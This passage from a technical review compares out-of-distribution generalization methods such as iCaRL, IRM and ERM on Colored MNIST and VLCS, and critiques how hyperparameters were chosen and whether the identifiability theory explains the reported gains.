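The predictions give a more useful test. The table shows accuracy in the test environment, in percent.

| Predictor | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST |
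|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.45 | 22.46 |
| IRM | 62.75 | 55.25 |
| iCaRL | 68.75 | 73.61 |
| ERM trained on greyscale images | 71.36 | 74.67 |
| Best possible without color | 75 | 75 |

On the digits, ERM is almost exactly as accurate as the color rule. iCaRL comes within 2.6 and 1.1 points of a network given no color information, which is about the best one could expect. IRM's accuracy varies widely between runs, with standard deviations of 9.6 and 12.4 points. In the earlier version, which had a factorized prior and 100 latents instead of 10, iCaRL scored 66.21 and 73.14, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.6.

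Results on this benchmark depend heavily on how researchers choose hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't fit). Choosing the settings that predict best on held-out data from the training environments favors models that rely on color, because color is right 85% of the time there and shape at most 75%. If researchers use the test environment instead, they tune the method on the environment it is supposed to handle unseen. Lu and colleagues reused the settings from the earlier work on IRM games, which is also the source of most of their baseline results, and state that they didn't use the test environment for validation. This is reasonable, although settings that others have used on a well-known benchmark can reflect some knowledge of its test environment.

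The method works here, but the identifiability theorem doesn't explain why. Color affects every lit pixel in the same way, and a generative model may well give such a feature its own coordinate even without an identifiability guarantee. Color is also the only feature whose relation to the label changes. A benchmark whose spurious feature was harder to separate from the rest of the image would be a better test of the recovery step.

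### Photographs

VLCS combines four collections of photographs that share five classes, such as dog and car. Each collection serves as an environment. A model is trained on three collections and tested on the fourth, and its accuracy is averaged over the four choices of test collection. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who developed iCaRL, that method reached an accuracy of 81.8%, against 77.4% for ERM and 78.4% for LaCIM, the model of Sun and colleagues that uses the label to help separate a causal block. This comparison is weak evidence about block models in general, because it covers one of them on one benchmark and was run by the developers of a competing method.

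For VLCS, Lu and colleagues followed the DomainBed guidelines, searching over hyperparameters and keeping the settings that did best on held-out data from the training environments. Both spurious and stable features raise accuracy on such data, so this criterion shouldn't favor a method that discards some of them. The 4.4-point gain over ERM is therefore more credible than if they had tuned on the test collection.

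The gain doesn't show that the model recovered the causes. Five classes and three training collections give 15 label-environment pairs, but for the model's 50 latents the theorem requires at least 101, even without the network in the prior. Unlike ERM, the model also has to reconstruct the whole photograph from its latents, which could itself improve accuracy. To separate these explanations, one could keep the trained model fixed and replace the chosen causes in the final predictor with all 50 latents, or with a random set of latents as large as the chosen one. If accuracy hardly changed, the gain would not come from the choice of causes.
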